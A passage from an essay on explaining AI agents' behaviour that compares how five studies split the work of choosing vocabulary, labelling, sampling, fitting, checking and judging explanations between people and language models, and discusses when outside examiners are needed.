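The examiner wouldn't need a new algorithm either. Sreedharan and colleagues' search only needs samples from the agent's model, so an outsider who can sample that model could run the search unchanged. The difference is who chooses the vocabulary, the region to sample and the minimum confidence. These choices affect a rule's confidence and the threshold it must meet, so they can determine whether an explanation reaches the user.

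Even an independent examiner has only the access the owner gives it, and a simulator may differ from the agent's own model. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) lets anyone make attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, but outsiders can't do this for models with private weights. An independent examiner can also be wrong, as GPT-6 Astra often was in the clinical audit when it reported problems beyond the planted flaws.

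### Who does which part

Whether "the machine" or "the human" should do the work depends on which part of it is meant. Someone has to choose the words, label examples of them, sample the system's behaviour, fit a model, check it, and judge whether it helps the person who asked. Five studies divided these tasks in different ways:

| Task | Sreedharan and colleagues: missing preconditions and costs | Verma and colleagues: capabilities | Yang and colleagues: robot skills | Liu and Yang: clinical audit | Patel and colleagues: attribution graphs |
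|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing words | Researchers and students | Researchers | GPT-5 | Trial's recorded facts | GPT-5 mini |
| Labelling | Researchers' scripts | Researchers' definitions | GPT-5 | Trial's records | GPT-5 mini |
| Sampling | Random walks | Planning program | GPT-5, a selection program and the robot | GPT-6 Astra | Researchers' prompts |
| Fitting | Search program | Questioning program | Rule-learning program | GPT-6 Astra | Tracing software and GPT-5 mini |
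| Checking | Researchers who knew the answers | Proofs, under stated assumptions | New planning problems | Scoring program | Language models and changes to activations |
| Judging | Students | Online workers | No users | No users | Researchers, for ten graphs |

Language models now do much of the work of choosing words and labelling examples, which Kambhampati and colleagues mostly left to people, and some of the sampling and fitting. This makes the argument from burden easier to act on than it was in 2021, because each user no longer has to provide hundreds of labels before a system can answer a question.

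When similar models do several of the tasks, they can make the same mistakes. Patel and colleagues compared GPT-5 mini's groups with groups made by people, using a language model as the judge. In one test, the judge had to pick which of ten feature descriptions belonged to a group. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 81% to 83% of the time for GPT-5 mini's groups of similar size. In a second test, the judge had to recognise texts that activated the features, and the scores were almost equal, at about 82%. The second test is fairer, because GPT-5 mini had formed its groups by comparing feature descriptions. That test's results suggest that the automatic groups are about as good as the human ones.

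Judging explanations is the hardest task to give to a machine. A language model can test whether an explanation helps it predict another model's behaviour, as Mayne and colleagues' predictors did, but it might succeed where a person would be confused. Three of the studies in the table had no users to judge the explanations, so their results can support claims about accuracy or planning, but not about whether the explanations helped the person who asked the question.

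The person who asked the question can quickly settle a doubtful case, such as whether a corner square counts as "next to" the box, and say whether the answer dealt with their question. If they are watching a game, the agent's owner can reasonably do everything else. A court or hospital has more reason to use a readable model where one performs well enough, and otherwise to have an outsider check the explanation, because the owner benefits from a convincing answer while a defendant or patient suffers if it is false.
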